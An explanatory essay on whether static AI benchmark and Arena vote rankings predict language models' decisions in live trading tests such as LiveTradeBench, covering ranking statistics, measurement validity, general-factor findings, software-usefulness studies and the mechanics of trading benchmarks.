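# Do static benchmark rankings predict decisions under uncertainty? Live financial markets as a test of AI evaluation

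## Static rankings, sequential decisions and what makes a test valid

Language models learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out tasks over many steps. People choosing between models usually start with a ranking. Some rankings are based on fixed sets of questions, and others on votes from people who read two answers and pick the better one. Readers tend to take a high rank as a sign of general ability, even at work that is nothing like the test.

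Managing money is work of that kind, and researchers have begun to test models on it through live trading, in which models manage portfolios at current market prices with real or simulated money. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models this way and found that a high place in a well-known vote-based ranking was not associated with better trading. The result bears on whether models that rank higher on static tests also make better decisions over time when outcomes are uncertain, in finance and elsewhere.

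### How answers become a ranking

A static benchmark is a test made of fixed, separate items, where no answer changes what the model faces next. In the simplest kind, each question has a known answer, and the score is the share of questions the model gets right. Models are then ranked by score. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) and GSM-8K (school mathematics) as typical examples, and says such tests are popular partly because they are cheap and easy to repeat.

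Newer rankings combine several tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's main index is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. One evaluation, a set of 1,000 very hard questions, counts for 10%. In others, the model does a job on a computer, so the index is less static than older rankings. The largest knowledge-work test uses business projects that span several simulated weeks, and a model may take up to 500 turns on a single task. But it completes each task in a separate run, without access to its earlier submissions. Later weeks may come with reference files that are the same for every model, so a poor first week doesn't hurt a model's results in the second.

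The best-known ranking by votes is Arena, which began as Chatbot Arena at UC Berkeley and was called LMArena until January 2026. A visitor types in any request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names, and votes cast after that don't count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena has collected more than 82 million votes.

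To turn votes into an order, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each language model gets one score, and the gap between two scores fixes how often one should beat the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A gap of zero means an even chance. A gap of 0.5 means that A wins about 62% of the time, and a gap of 1 means about 73%. A computer looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Each tie counts as both a win and a loss, at half the weight of a clear vote, and a final rescaling turns the scores into the four-digit numbers on the site. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) describes both steps. The formula can also predict results for pairs that no visitor has compared. If A leads B by 0.5 and B leads C by 0.5, then A should beat C about 73% of the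 time.

This convenience rests on the assumption that the site draws its match-ups without bias, an issue *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points to. It also assumes that a single score per model is enough. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this second assumption on 1.8 million votes and found that it fails for closely related models. The larger version of Meta's Llama 3 won 64.7% of the decisive votes between it and the smaller version, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. However, correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

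Near-ties matter more to anyone reading ranks. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking code, includes a sample leaderboard from votes released in July 2025. OpenAI's o3 is fourth with 1,079 points (95% interval 1,073 to 1,086), and DeepSeek-R1 is seventh with 1,074 (1,067 to 1,082). Chiang and colleagues handle such cases by ranking each model according to how many others have their whole interval above its own. Under that rule, five models in the sample would share second place.

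Arena presents its leaderboards as an alternative to static benchmarks because its questions are always fresh. For a question about decisions, though, the two kinds of ranking are alike in the way that matters, because both are built from separate judgments of single answers. An Arena vote covers one exchange, often a very short one (conversations in the 2024 data averaged 1.3 turns), and the site then draws a new pair of models and starts again. Here, "static ranking" therefore means any ordering of models by static benchmark scores or by human votes on single answers, including Arena's.

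### Three days with one stock

Suppose an investor has $100 and decides each morning how much of it to hold in a single stock and how much in cash. The stock rises 10% on Monday, falls 20% on Tuesday and rises 25% on Wednesday. An investor who stays fully invested has $110 on Monday evening, $88 on Tuesday and $110 at the end. One who holds cash on Tuesday but is otherwise fully invested ends with $137.50. Both made the same choice on Wednesday, but the first earned $22 and the second $27.50, because their different choices on Tuesday had left them with different amounts to invest. A third investor, who was fully invested until Tuesday evening and then sold out of fear, ends with $88.

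The investor faces a sequential decision, which is a choice made before its outcome is known and whose consequences carry over into later choices. On an exam with three questions, by contrast, a wrong answer to the second changes neither the wording of the third nor the one point it is worth.

Four things make such choices harder than exam questions. The investor can see prices and news, but not the true state of a company or the plans of other traders. Feedback is delayed and noisy, so Tuesday's loss may reflect poor judgement or bad luck, and a sensible purchase can look foolish for months. The consequences of each choice persist, as the two Wednesdays show. The market also changes regardless of what the investor does, so a habit that made money in spring may lose it by autumn.

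The third difficulty is milder in markets than in some other settings. A small investor's trades change the investor's own holdings but barely move prices, as Yu and colleagues assume for the heavily traded assets in their test. In percentage terms, both Wednesdays offered the same 25%. Trading fees, or a rule that closes an account after heavy losses, would make each day's results depend more on earlier decisions. The difficulty is greater for a doctor or a military commander, because each action changes the situation itself.

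*Seq@K* (2026) compared two ways of giving a model five attempts at a task: five independent tries, or five in a row with a checker's comments after each. On one set of 30 tasks, one of the seven models ranked last with independent tries but tied for first when it could use the comments. This suggests that a ranking based on separate attempts may not hold when the attempts are linked. However, 30 tasks is a small sample, and the test was very different from a stock market because the comments were prompt and detailed and the task did not change.

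### What a score has to show

Psychologists and education researchers have long studied when a test score can stand in for the real performance it should predict, which they call the criterion. For a university entrance exam, the criterion might be grades two years later. For a model that manages money, it is the quality of the model's decisions over time, and profit is one imperfect measure of it.

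Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that would recur if someone repeated the measurement. If lasting differences between models account for 9 units of the variance in their scores and chance accounts for 3, reliability is 9 / (9 + 3), or 0.75. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) describes a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience whom a statistical model of "teacher effectiveness" scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teachers rarely change that much in a year, so the score mostly reflected chance or something other than the teacher's effectiveness.

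Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A perfectly repeatable score can still lack it. Jacobs and Wallach discuss income as a measure of socioeconomic status. Payroll records may be exact, but income will consistently understate the status of a wealthy artist who earns little. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts a later criterion. For AI systems, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes it as whether the score predicts performance in real-world deployment. Authors use these terms slightly differently. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), for instance, uses "criterion validity" for agreement with tests of similar things.

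A ranking can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. Arena's votes may measure very well which answers people like and still be little help in choosing a model to run a portfolio. It is also easy to dismiss a useful test by mistake, because a missing correlation can come from an unreliable criterion as well as from a useless test.

Süß and Kretzschmar (2018), in *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, recount how early researchers had volunteers run simulated towns and businesses, found no correlation between intelligence tests and success, and concluded that managing a complex system was a separate ability. That conclusion was premature, because most of the volunteers' scores came from a single run, which is too little to measure ability reliably. A later meta-analysis found an average correlation with general intelligence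 of 0.43, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.49. The correlation was higher for tiny artificial systems with reliable scoring (0.58) than for lifelike ones (0.34), a gap that Süß and Kretzschmar attribute partly to reliability and partly to the background knowledge that lifelike tasks require. These results don't settle anything about language models, but they are a good reason to distrust a correlation near zero until somebody has checked how repeatable the outcome is.

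### Comparing two orderings

Studies that set rankings against trading results often report a Spearman rank correlation. It runs from +1, when two orderings agree completely, through 0, when they have no overall tendency to agree, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. Here are five invented models:

| Model | Static rank | Return | Return rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
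| A | 1 | 2% | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1% | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | −1% | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 10. With n models and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. Five models can finish in 120 different orders, and 27 of those give 0.5 or more, so a random order would produce a correlation at least this high more than one time in five.

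A single result can also change the correlation substantially. With A's static score and everything about the other four models unchanged, the correlation would be 0.9 if model A had earned 6% instead of 2%, and −0.1 if it had lost 2%. The calculation also ignores the size of the gaps, so B's lead over D would count the same if it were forty percentage points instead of one.

### Why evaluators turn to markets

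Markets are attractive for testing decisions for three reasons. First, nobody has the answers yet. Chiang and colleagues raise the problem that questions in static test sets can end up in later models' training data, but next month's share prices are not in anyone's training data. Second, the outcome is a number, so voters or judges aren't needed to decide who did better. Third, the supply of tests never runs out, because every trading day provides a new one.

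The number has a weakness, because a good outcome doesn't always mean the decision was good. *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World* gives the example of a lottery winner, who deserves congratulations on the luck but no credit for foresight, because the ticket was a bad buy at the time. A fair judge of a decision considers what the decider knew or could have found out when making it, and how well they used that information. People find this hard. Baron and Hershey showed in 1988 that people rate the same decision more highly when it turns out well, and *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* reports a replication of the effect.

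A profit table has this bias. If a stock has a 60% chance of rising 10% each day and a 40% chance of falling 10%, buying it gains 2% a day on average. An investor who knows these odds and can bear the losses is right to buy, but will still lose money over three days about 35% of the time. Whenever that happens, a rival who bet against the stock on all three days makes a profit and ranks higher, even though each of those bets was a bad decision.

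## What a benchmark must show before its ranking can stand for performance in use

A leaderboard is direct evidence of how models performed on a test's items. Anyone who picks a model to manage money because of its rank relies on three further inferences: from the answers to a score, from the score to an ability, and from the ability to performance outside the test. Any one of these inferences can fail even if the other two hold.

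Psychologists developed this approach for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, traces construct validity to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. In 1989 Samuel Messick extended validity to the actions people take based on a score. Michael Kane later recommended writing out each step from answers to decision as an argument, so that critics can look for the weakest one. *Measurement to Meaning*, by Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), is one of several recent papers that call for the same approach in AI.

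### From answers to performance

A benchmark score is only as reliable as the marking. In coding benchmarks, an answer usually counts as correct if it passes a set of automated tests, which often come from open-source projects. OpenAI points out that these tests can be too strict, because a developer wrote them to check one particular fix rather than every fix that would work.

A model's score also depends on how the test presents its questions. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares new results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks with an older collection that included 14 of the same benchmarks. The two sets of results largely agreed on ten of these, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. On the other four the average was only 0.25, probably because the older project had given the models worked examples before the questions. Only three models appeared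 in both collections, so these averages are rough. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and describes the noise in their combined scores as substantial. Evidence for the first inference therefore includes a check of the answer key, repeated runs, varied prompts and error bars.

Evaluators need to define an ability before they can infer it from a benchmark score. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) separates a broad "background concept" from a "systematized concept", which is precise enough to measure. The test and its individual results come after both. Wallach and colleagues find that AI researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the test. For a trader, the background concept might be good judgement under uncertainty.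 The systematized concept could be sizing each bet according to the odds and the money available, and changing course when the evidence changes. An evaluator who has written this down can see that an exam on accounting rules covers little of it.

In one question from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by accuracy on BBQ agree more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks.

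The last inference, from an ability to performance in use, needs results from the new setting or one close to it. A model may be very good at valuing companies on paper and still lose money because it abandons its plan after a bad week. Checking the valuation test, however thoroughly, would not reveal this. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) makes the related criticism that researchers treated the field's most influential benchmarks as measures of general progress, which the tests could not support.

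### How much evidence benchmark papers supply

*Measuring what Matters* shows how often benchmark makers supply such evidence. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then read these, kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

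Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, though the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested.

About half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity. That count is generous, since it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' aims better than earlier ones. As evidence about performance in use, 31.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

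These percentages are approximate. When a second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, agreement was moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also covers academic papers, not the commercial indexes that many buyers consult. Even so, *Measuring what Matters* indicates that benchmark makers usually haven't tried to check whether their rankings hold up elsewhere.

### Convergent, discriminant and incremental evidence

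Convergent evidence is strong agreement between measures that should capture the same thing, and discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between measures of different things. Both ideas come from a 1959 paper by Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, and Desai and colleagues adapted them for AI benchmarks. They grouped benchmarks by what each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning or knowledge, and asked whether rankings agree more within a group than between groups. They dropped eight benchmarks for formatting problems or too little spread, leaving 48.

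Capability benchmarks showed good convergence but poor discrimination. Rankings on two reasoning tests agreed with each other, but they often agreed just as well with rankings on knowledge tests. The way a benchmark scores answers (multiple choice, exact match or another model as judge) predicted agreement between rankings better than its supposed subject did, with a coefficient of 0.275 for scoring method and 0.138 for subject. A model that leads a "reasoning" table may therefore owe its place to general strength or to the answer format rather than to reasoning. The study also excluded every benchmark that needs more than one exchange, so it can't show whether tests of sequential decisions would rank models differently from the other tests.

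Convergent evidence that a static ranking predicts trading would have to start with the trading results. Models that do well in American shares should also tend to do well in other markets, or in other tests of decisions under uncertainty. If the models' order in each market were unrelated to their order in the others, there would be no single trading ability for a ranking to predict. The static ranking should then agree with these measures too.

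Discriminant evidence would rule out reasons for the agreement that are unrelated to judgement. If highly ranked models happened to hold more shares and less cash while the market rose, they would earn more, but the link between rank and profit would reflect risk-taking and would reverse in a falling market. A link could also arise because weaker models make formatting errors when they place orders, which would be useful to know but isn't evidence about judgement.

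Incremental evidence shows that a score improves on the predictions people could make without it. Suppose a general capability index correlates at 0.5 with trading results, and a finance exam correlates at 0.45 with them. The index alone accounts for 25% of the variance in results (0.5 squared). If the exam correlates at 0.9 with the index, adding the exam leaves that figure at 25%, because its correlation with trading results comes entirely from what it shares with the index (0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45). If the exam and the index correlated at only 0.5, together they would account for about 30%.

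A static ranking should at least predict performance in use better than a model's release date does, since the date is easy to look up. Newer models tend to be better at most things, so a ranking could correlate with profit across several years of models and still not help in choosing between two released in the same month.

### One factor behind many scores

The best argument for expecting benchmark rankings to carry over to use is that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's scores on very different mental tests. A single component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). This general factor also predicts job performance, even though jobs, unlike the tests, don't consist largely of separate items.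 Static tests can therefore predict performance over time, at least in people.

To find such a factor, researchers look for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If there are k benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r, this first component accounts for a share of

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If five benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.875, the first principal component explains 90% of the variance in their standardized scores. This share depends on the number of benchmarks as well as on how strongly they correlate. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 75% for two benchmarks and 55% for ten. Percentages from collections of different sizes are therefore hard to compare.

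*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) condensed many benchmark scores into a few measures of capability and used them to predict results on other tasks. According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac found in the same year that one factor accounted for about 66% of the variance across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a single general factor, though some tests with similar content were still correlated beyond what that factor explained.

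Two papers from 2026 report similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* attributes 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks to one factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* reports a share of almost 70%, with signs of up to two further factors. Krakauer's 90% comes from only 19 models and five benchmarks.

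*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports a smaller share, about half, in data covering a wider range of tasks. The data are especially relevant to trading because they include some long tasks. Balrog, a set of games that a model plays over many moves, has a weight of 0.27 in the general component, close to the 0.30 for a test of difficult science questions, so at least some skill at sequential decisions goes with skill at exams. But a weaker second component, on the border of statistical significance, has its largest weights mostly on long tasks such as office work on a computer. Claude models do best on this component and relatively less well on advanced mathematics and images.

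The cause of the general factor affects whether benchmark performance transfers to other tasks. In what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. However, a better model should trade better without any special effort in the deep world, while in the contingent world it would do so only if its developer had worked on something close to trading. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent view.

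Kearns argues that the general factor largely reflects model size, and that a statistical model which separates size from ability better predicts results on unseen benchmarks. Krakauer attributes some of the correlation between benchmarks to time, since a collection will show high correlations if it includes both early models that are bad at everything and recent ones that are good at everything.

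Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73, but benchmarks that cover models from many years tend to show higher correlations than those that cover only recent ones. Trading tests usually compare models released close together. Suppose static scores correlate at 0.7 with a measure of performance in use across a mix of old and new models. Among recent models whose static scores are half as spread out, the standard correction for a narrower range gives an expected correlation of about 0.44. The narrower range could therefore explain part of any drop in correlation between benchmark studies and market studies.

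The factor may also be weakening. Krakauer reports that the first component's share of variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 on. But the second group contains only four models, far too few to establish a trend.

### When code passes the tests

Researchers can check the last inference more directly in software, where they can compare test results with the judgement of the people who would use the code. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects, and a model's fix counts as working if it passes automated tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 fixes that five models had written for 95 of the problems. METR didn't tell them who or what had written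 the fixes.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. After this correction, acceptance still averaged 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some had poor style or ignored the project's standards, and others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the problem.

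This is strong evidence against reading a pass rate as the share of real work a model can do, but weaker evidence against the ranking. If maintainers had rejected half of every model's passing fixes, all the scores would have fallen and the order would have stayed the same. The order changes only if some models lose more than others, and there is a hint that they do. GPT-5 passed the automated tests on 61 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, yet METR judged GPT-5's code quality, which mattered to maintainers, to be substantially weaker than that of the Claude models.

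METR also doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had a single attempt, while human developers normally revise their work after comments. The benchmark reduced a process with several rounds to a single answer, much as a finance exam would with trading.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) provides another measure of usefulness, from a randomised trial. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. At the time, leading models could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified unaided, so good static scores coincided with slower work for these users.

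Later data weakly suggest instead that AI saves developers time. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took an estimated 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

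Both intervals are consistent with no effect, and some of the people most likely to benefit were missing. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had left out some tasks for the same reason. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the estimates, but that the data are too distorted to show how much larger.

Both trials compared work with AI to work without it, so neither shows whether a higher-ranked model helps more than a lower-ranked one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published in November 2026, comes closer. Participants received either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 at random and had eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times, as expected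 if progress on benchmarks carries over to use. But the pilot covers only one task and two models a generation apart, which is an easier comparison than most buyers face.

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch would apply to an employee. GPT-6 Astra also shared first place on Epoch's index of general capability, so the index was a fair guide to which model would come out near the top. But it was a poor guide to whether that model could do the job, since Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. Hong (2026) reports on a later round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*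 None of the newer models met the employee standard either, including the two at the top of the index.

Gains can also disappear after a model has done its part well. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. The tools made coding more productive, but the output of finished software didn't rise to match. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer and led to more revisions. Similarly, a good trading forecast may earn nothing if the surrounding software places the order late or fees use up the gain.

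### What a correlation near zero would mean in markets

Several trading tests have found little or no link between a model's rank on static benchmarks and its return. The software evidence is a reason to take these results seriously, but not to assume they have only one explanation.

The static ranking may be a poor predictor because its top models are nearly tied, or because the score depends on answer format or on what voters like to read. If so, the ranking should also be poor at predicting performance on other uncertain tasks, such as forecasting elections or sales, which an evaluator can check without making any trades.

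The returns may instead be a poor criterion, like the single runs in the early studies of simulated towns. If the same model runs twice over the same weeks and finishes second once and ninth once, no ranking could predict its place. Repeated runs over the same weeks would show how much results vary by chance from run to run. Finding out whether those weeks favored a particular style of investing would require runs in other periods and other markets.

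The third possibility is that static tests and trading draw on different abilities. This is the most interesting explanation and needs the most evidence. Each ranking would have to be repeatable and agree with other tests of the same kind. The two rankings would also have to disagree across a group of models varied enough to reveal a link if one existed. A trading test that runs a dozen recent models once each can't establish this, however close to zero its correlation with static rankings is.

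If trading returns are mostly luck, a low rank in a trading table gives someone choosing a model no reason to pass over one that does well on static tests. If trading and static tests require different abilities, the static ranking should count for little in that choice, and only a test that involves decisions over time can replace it.

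## How a live trading test of language models works

Yu and colleagues ran LiveTradeBench for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each model started with $1,000 of simulated money for American stocks and $500 for Polymarket, a website where people bet on events such as interest-rate changes and ceasefires. The prices were real and current. Each trading day, a model received a description of its account and the market, and replied with a new allocation of its money.

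### One decision

For stocks, the description lists what the model holds, how it divided its money on earlier days and what it has earned so far. It also gives current prices, up to ten days of price history, and headlines and short summaries of news from the previous three days. It leaves out news from the day itself to reduce the risk of leaking information from after the decision. The model can choose among 15 large companies, including Apple, Tesla and Walmart, and cash, which earns no interest.

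The model outputs a short explanation and a weight for each asset, which is the fraction of the account to put into it. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The surrounding software calculates the trades needed to reach these weights and executes them at the next day's prices.

In symbols, qᵢ is the number of units of asset i in the account, pᵢ is its price, aᵢ is the weight the model chose and v is the value of the whole account. The update from day t to day t+1 is

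v(t+1) = Σ qᵢ(t) × pᵢ(t+1)

qᵢ(t+1) = v(t+1) × aᵢ(t) / pᵢ(t+1)

The software first values the old holdings at the new prices, and then divides that value according to the weights. Here is one step with two invented stocks, for an account worth $1,000 on day 1:

| | Units, day 1 | Price, day 1 | Weight chosen, day 1 | Price, day 2 | Value before trading | Value after trading | Units after trading |
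|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock A | 4 | $100 | 0.5 | $110 | $440 | $505 | 4.59 |
| Stock B | 6 | $50 | 0.2 | $45 | $270 | $202 | 4.49 |
| Cash | 300 | $1 | 0.3 | $1 | $300 | $303 | 303 |
| Total | | | 1.0 | | $1,010 | $1,010 | |

The software sells $68 of stock B, buys $65 of stock A and keeps the other $3 as cash. The total stays at $1,010 because the test charges no trading costs.

The model decided to buy more of stock A when it cost $100, but the software bought it at $110. The $10 gain on day 2 came entirely from the old holdings. The new weights affect the account's returns only from day 3, so under these equations a correct forecast about day 2 alone would have earned the model nothing. If stock A rises 5% on day 3 and stock B doesn't move, the account gains 0.5 × 5%, or 2.5%.

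### From account values to scores

The return on day t is r(t) = (v(t) − v(t−1)) / v(t−1). Yu and colleagues calculate five scores from these returns and the account values. The last column shows each score for an invented account worth $1,000, $1,020, $990, $1,010 and $1,030 on successive days.

| Score | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative return | (final value − starting value) / starting value | 3% |
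| Volatility | √(Σ (r(t) − average return)² / (number of returns − 1)) | 2.47% a day |
| Sharpe ratio | (average return − risk-free rate) / volatility | 0.31 a day |
| Maximum drawdown | largest (highest value so far − current value) / highest value so far | 2.94% |
| Win rate | days with a positive return / all days | 75% |

The risk-free rate is the return on an investment with no risk. Yu and colleagues use the yield on short-term US government debt for stocks and zero for Polymarket. The example also uses zero.

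Analysts usually convert daily volatility and Sharpe ratios to yearly figures by multiplying them by √252, because a year has about 252 trading days. In the example, this gives a yearly volatility of 39% and a yearly Sharpe ratio of 4.9. The stock volatilities in LiveTradeBench, about 10%, only make sense as yearly figures, although the paper's formula omits the conversion.

An account can do well on one of these scores and badly on another. A model that gains 0.1% on 40 days and loses 1% on ten has a win rate of 80% and a loss of about 6%. The Sharpe ratio can mislead when a model hardly trades, as happened in Agent Market Arena, a second live test that Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran for two months and describe in *When Agents Trade*. One of their agents earned only 0.44% on Bitcoin but had a high annualized Sharpe ratio of 2.45, which they took as a sign that memory helps an agent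 adapt to volatile markets.

That agent's yearly volatility was 1.08%, while Bitcoin's was about 30%. All of its figures are consistent with it staying out of the market on 41 of 42 days and making 0.44% on the other. If an agent makes a profit on one day out of n and has no return on the rest, its yearly Sharpe ratio is √(252/n) regardless of the profit's size, which gives 2.45 for 42 days.

### How the rules shape a result

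Simulated accounts usually fill every order at the displayed price, but real exchanges don't. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to bet on Kalshi, another exchange for bets on events. Kalshi often rejected their orders because nobody would trade at that price. Four newer models traded with simulated money and had every order filled, so the two groups' returns aren't comparable.

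Real accounts also pay the spread, the gap between the price for buyers and the price for sellers. In these markets it was often 2 to 5 cents on a contract that pays at most $1. A model that buys at 50 cents and can sell at only 48 has already lost 4% of its stake. Prediction Arena values holdings at the selling price so that this loss shows immediately.

*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) illustrates how much such assumptions matter. In simulations on past data, agents returned 48.6% on average with ideal execution, 42.3% with realistic execution and 33.0% with added delays. The fill rate, or how much of the agents' orders went through, fell from 96.5% to 87.6% and then 72.2%. A contest with real money, such as Alpha Arena, includes these frictions automatically.

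The choice of assets affects which ability a test measures. Prediction Arena offered a fixed list of 29 kinds of Kalshi market, from share indices to film awards. But weather markets made up 71–97% of each model's settled bets, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the test largely measured weather forecasting. The same six models lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket, where they could search for their own bets. The smaller loss might reflect better choices, or it might reflect caution, since one of the six made no Polymarket trades.

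Limits on positions also affect how models can trade. Prediction Arena caps the position in each market at 15% of the account so that one bad bet can't end a model's test, but the cap also stops a model from betting heavily when it has found a bargain. LiveTradeBench has no such cap on stocks, but it doesn't allow short selling, which means selling a borrowed asset to profit if its price falls. A model that expects every stock to fall can only move into cash.

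Agent Market Arena allows short selling, and Tesla's shares rose 47% during its test. Results on Tesla ranged from a 41% gain to a 39% loss. Without short selling, an agent that wrongly expected a fall could have stayed in cash and lost nothing. A ban on short selling therefore reduces both the losses from wrongly predicting a fall and the profits from correctly predicting one.

Leverage means borrowing to take a larger position than the money put up for it. With five times leverage, a 20% fall wipes out the whole stake, and an exchange will usually close the position before then. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) followed hundreds of agents trading cryptocurrency contracts, mostly with simulated money. The agents' median leverage was five times in both calm and volatile markets. The simulation closed losing positions much later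 than the real exchange would have, so some positions that a real account would have lost may have recovered.

Trading costs can change a ranking because some models trade much more than others. At a cost of 0.1% of the amount traded, a model that trades 30% of its account every day loses about 1.5% over 50 days, while one that trades 2% a day loses 0.1%. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) points out that charging a commission still leaves out the spread, the effect of large orders on prices, the cost of borrowing, unfilled orders and delays.

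Running the model also costs money. In a comparison by Barton and colleagues, 416 decisions cost $8.25 with Qwen3.7-Plus and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5. At those rates, 50 daily decisions would use up 0.1% of a $1,000 account with Qwen3.7-Plus and 2.4% with Claude Fable 5. Either cost would be negligible for a $1 million account.

Tests also differ in how often models decide. Models decide once a day in LiveTradeBench and every 15 to 45 minutes in Prediction Arena. Even a small shift in timing can change the result. When Barton and colleagues ran identical agents 15 minutes apart, one agent in a pair lost $88 and the other gained $21.

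The length of a test and the number of runs determine how far a result might generalise. LiveTradeBench covers a single period of about ten weeks and reports one account per model in each market. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) argues that nobody can repeat a live test, since the same weeks won't come again, and that models trade very differently from one run to the next. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) found that two runs of the same model in replays of past markets ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Evaluators can still get several runs from a live test by running several copies of each model at the same time.

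### When trades move prices

LiveTradeBench assumes that a model's trades don't move prices. This is reasonable for a $1,000 account buying shares in Apple or Nvidia, but less safe on Polymarket, where there may be few offers at the displayed price.

One of the paper's sample prompts seems to show the problem. In it, a bet that the US would enter a recession in 2025 cost 5 cents, and the opposite bet cost 93 cents. One of the two had to pay $1, so anyone who could buy both at those prices would make 2 cents without risk. Such opportunities rarely last, so a real buyer would probably have paid more for at least one of the bets.

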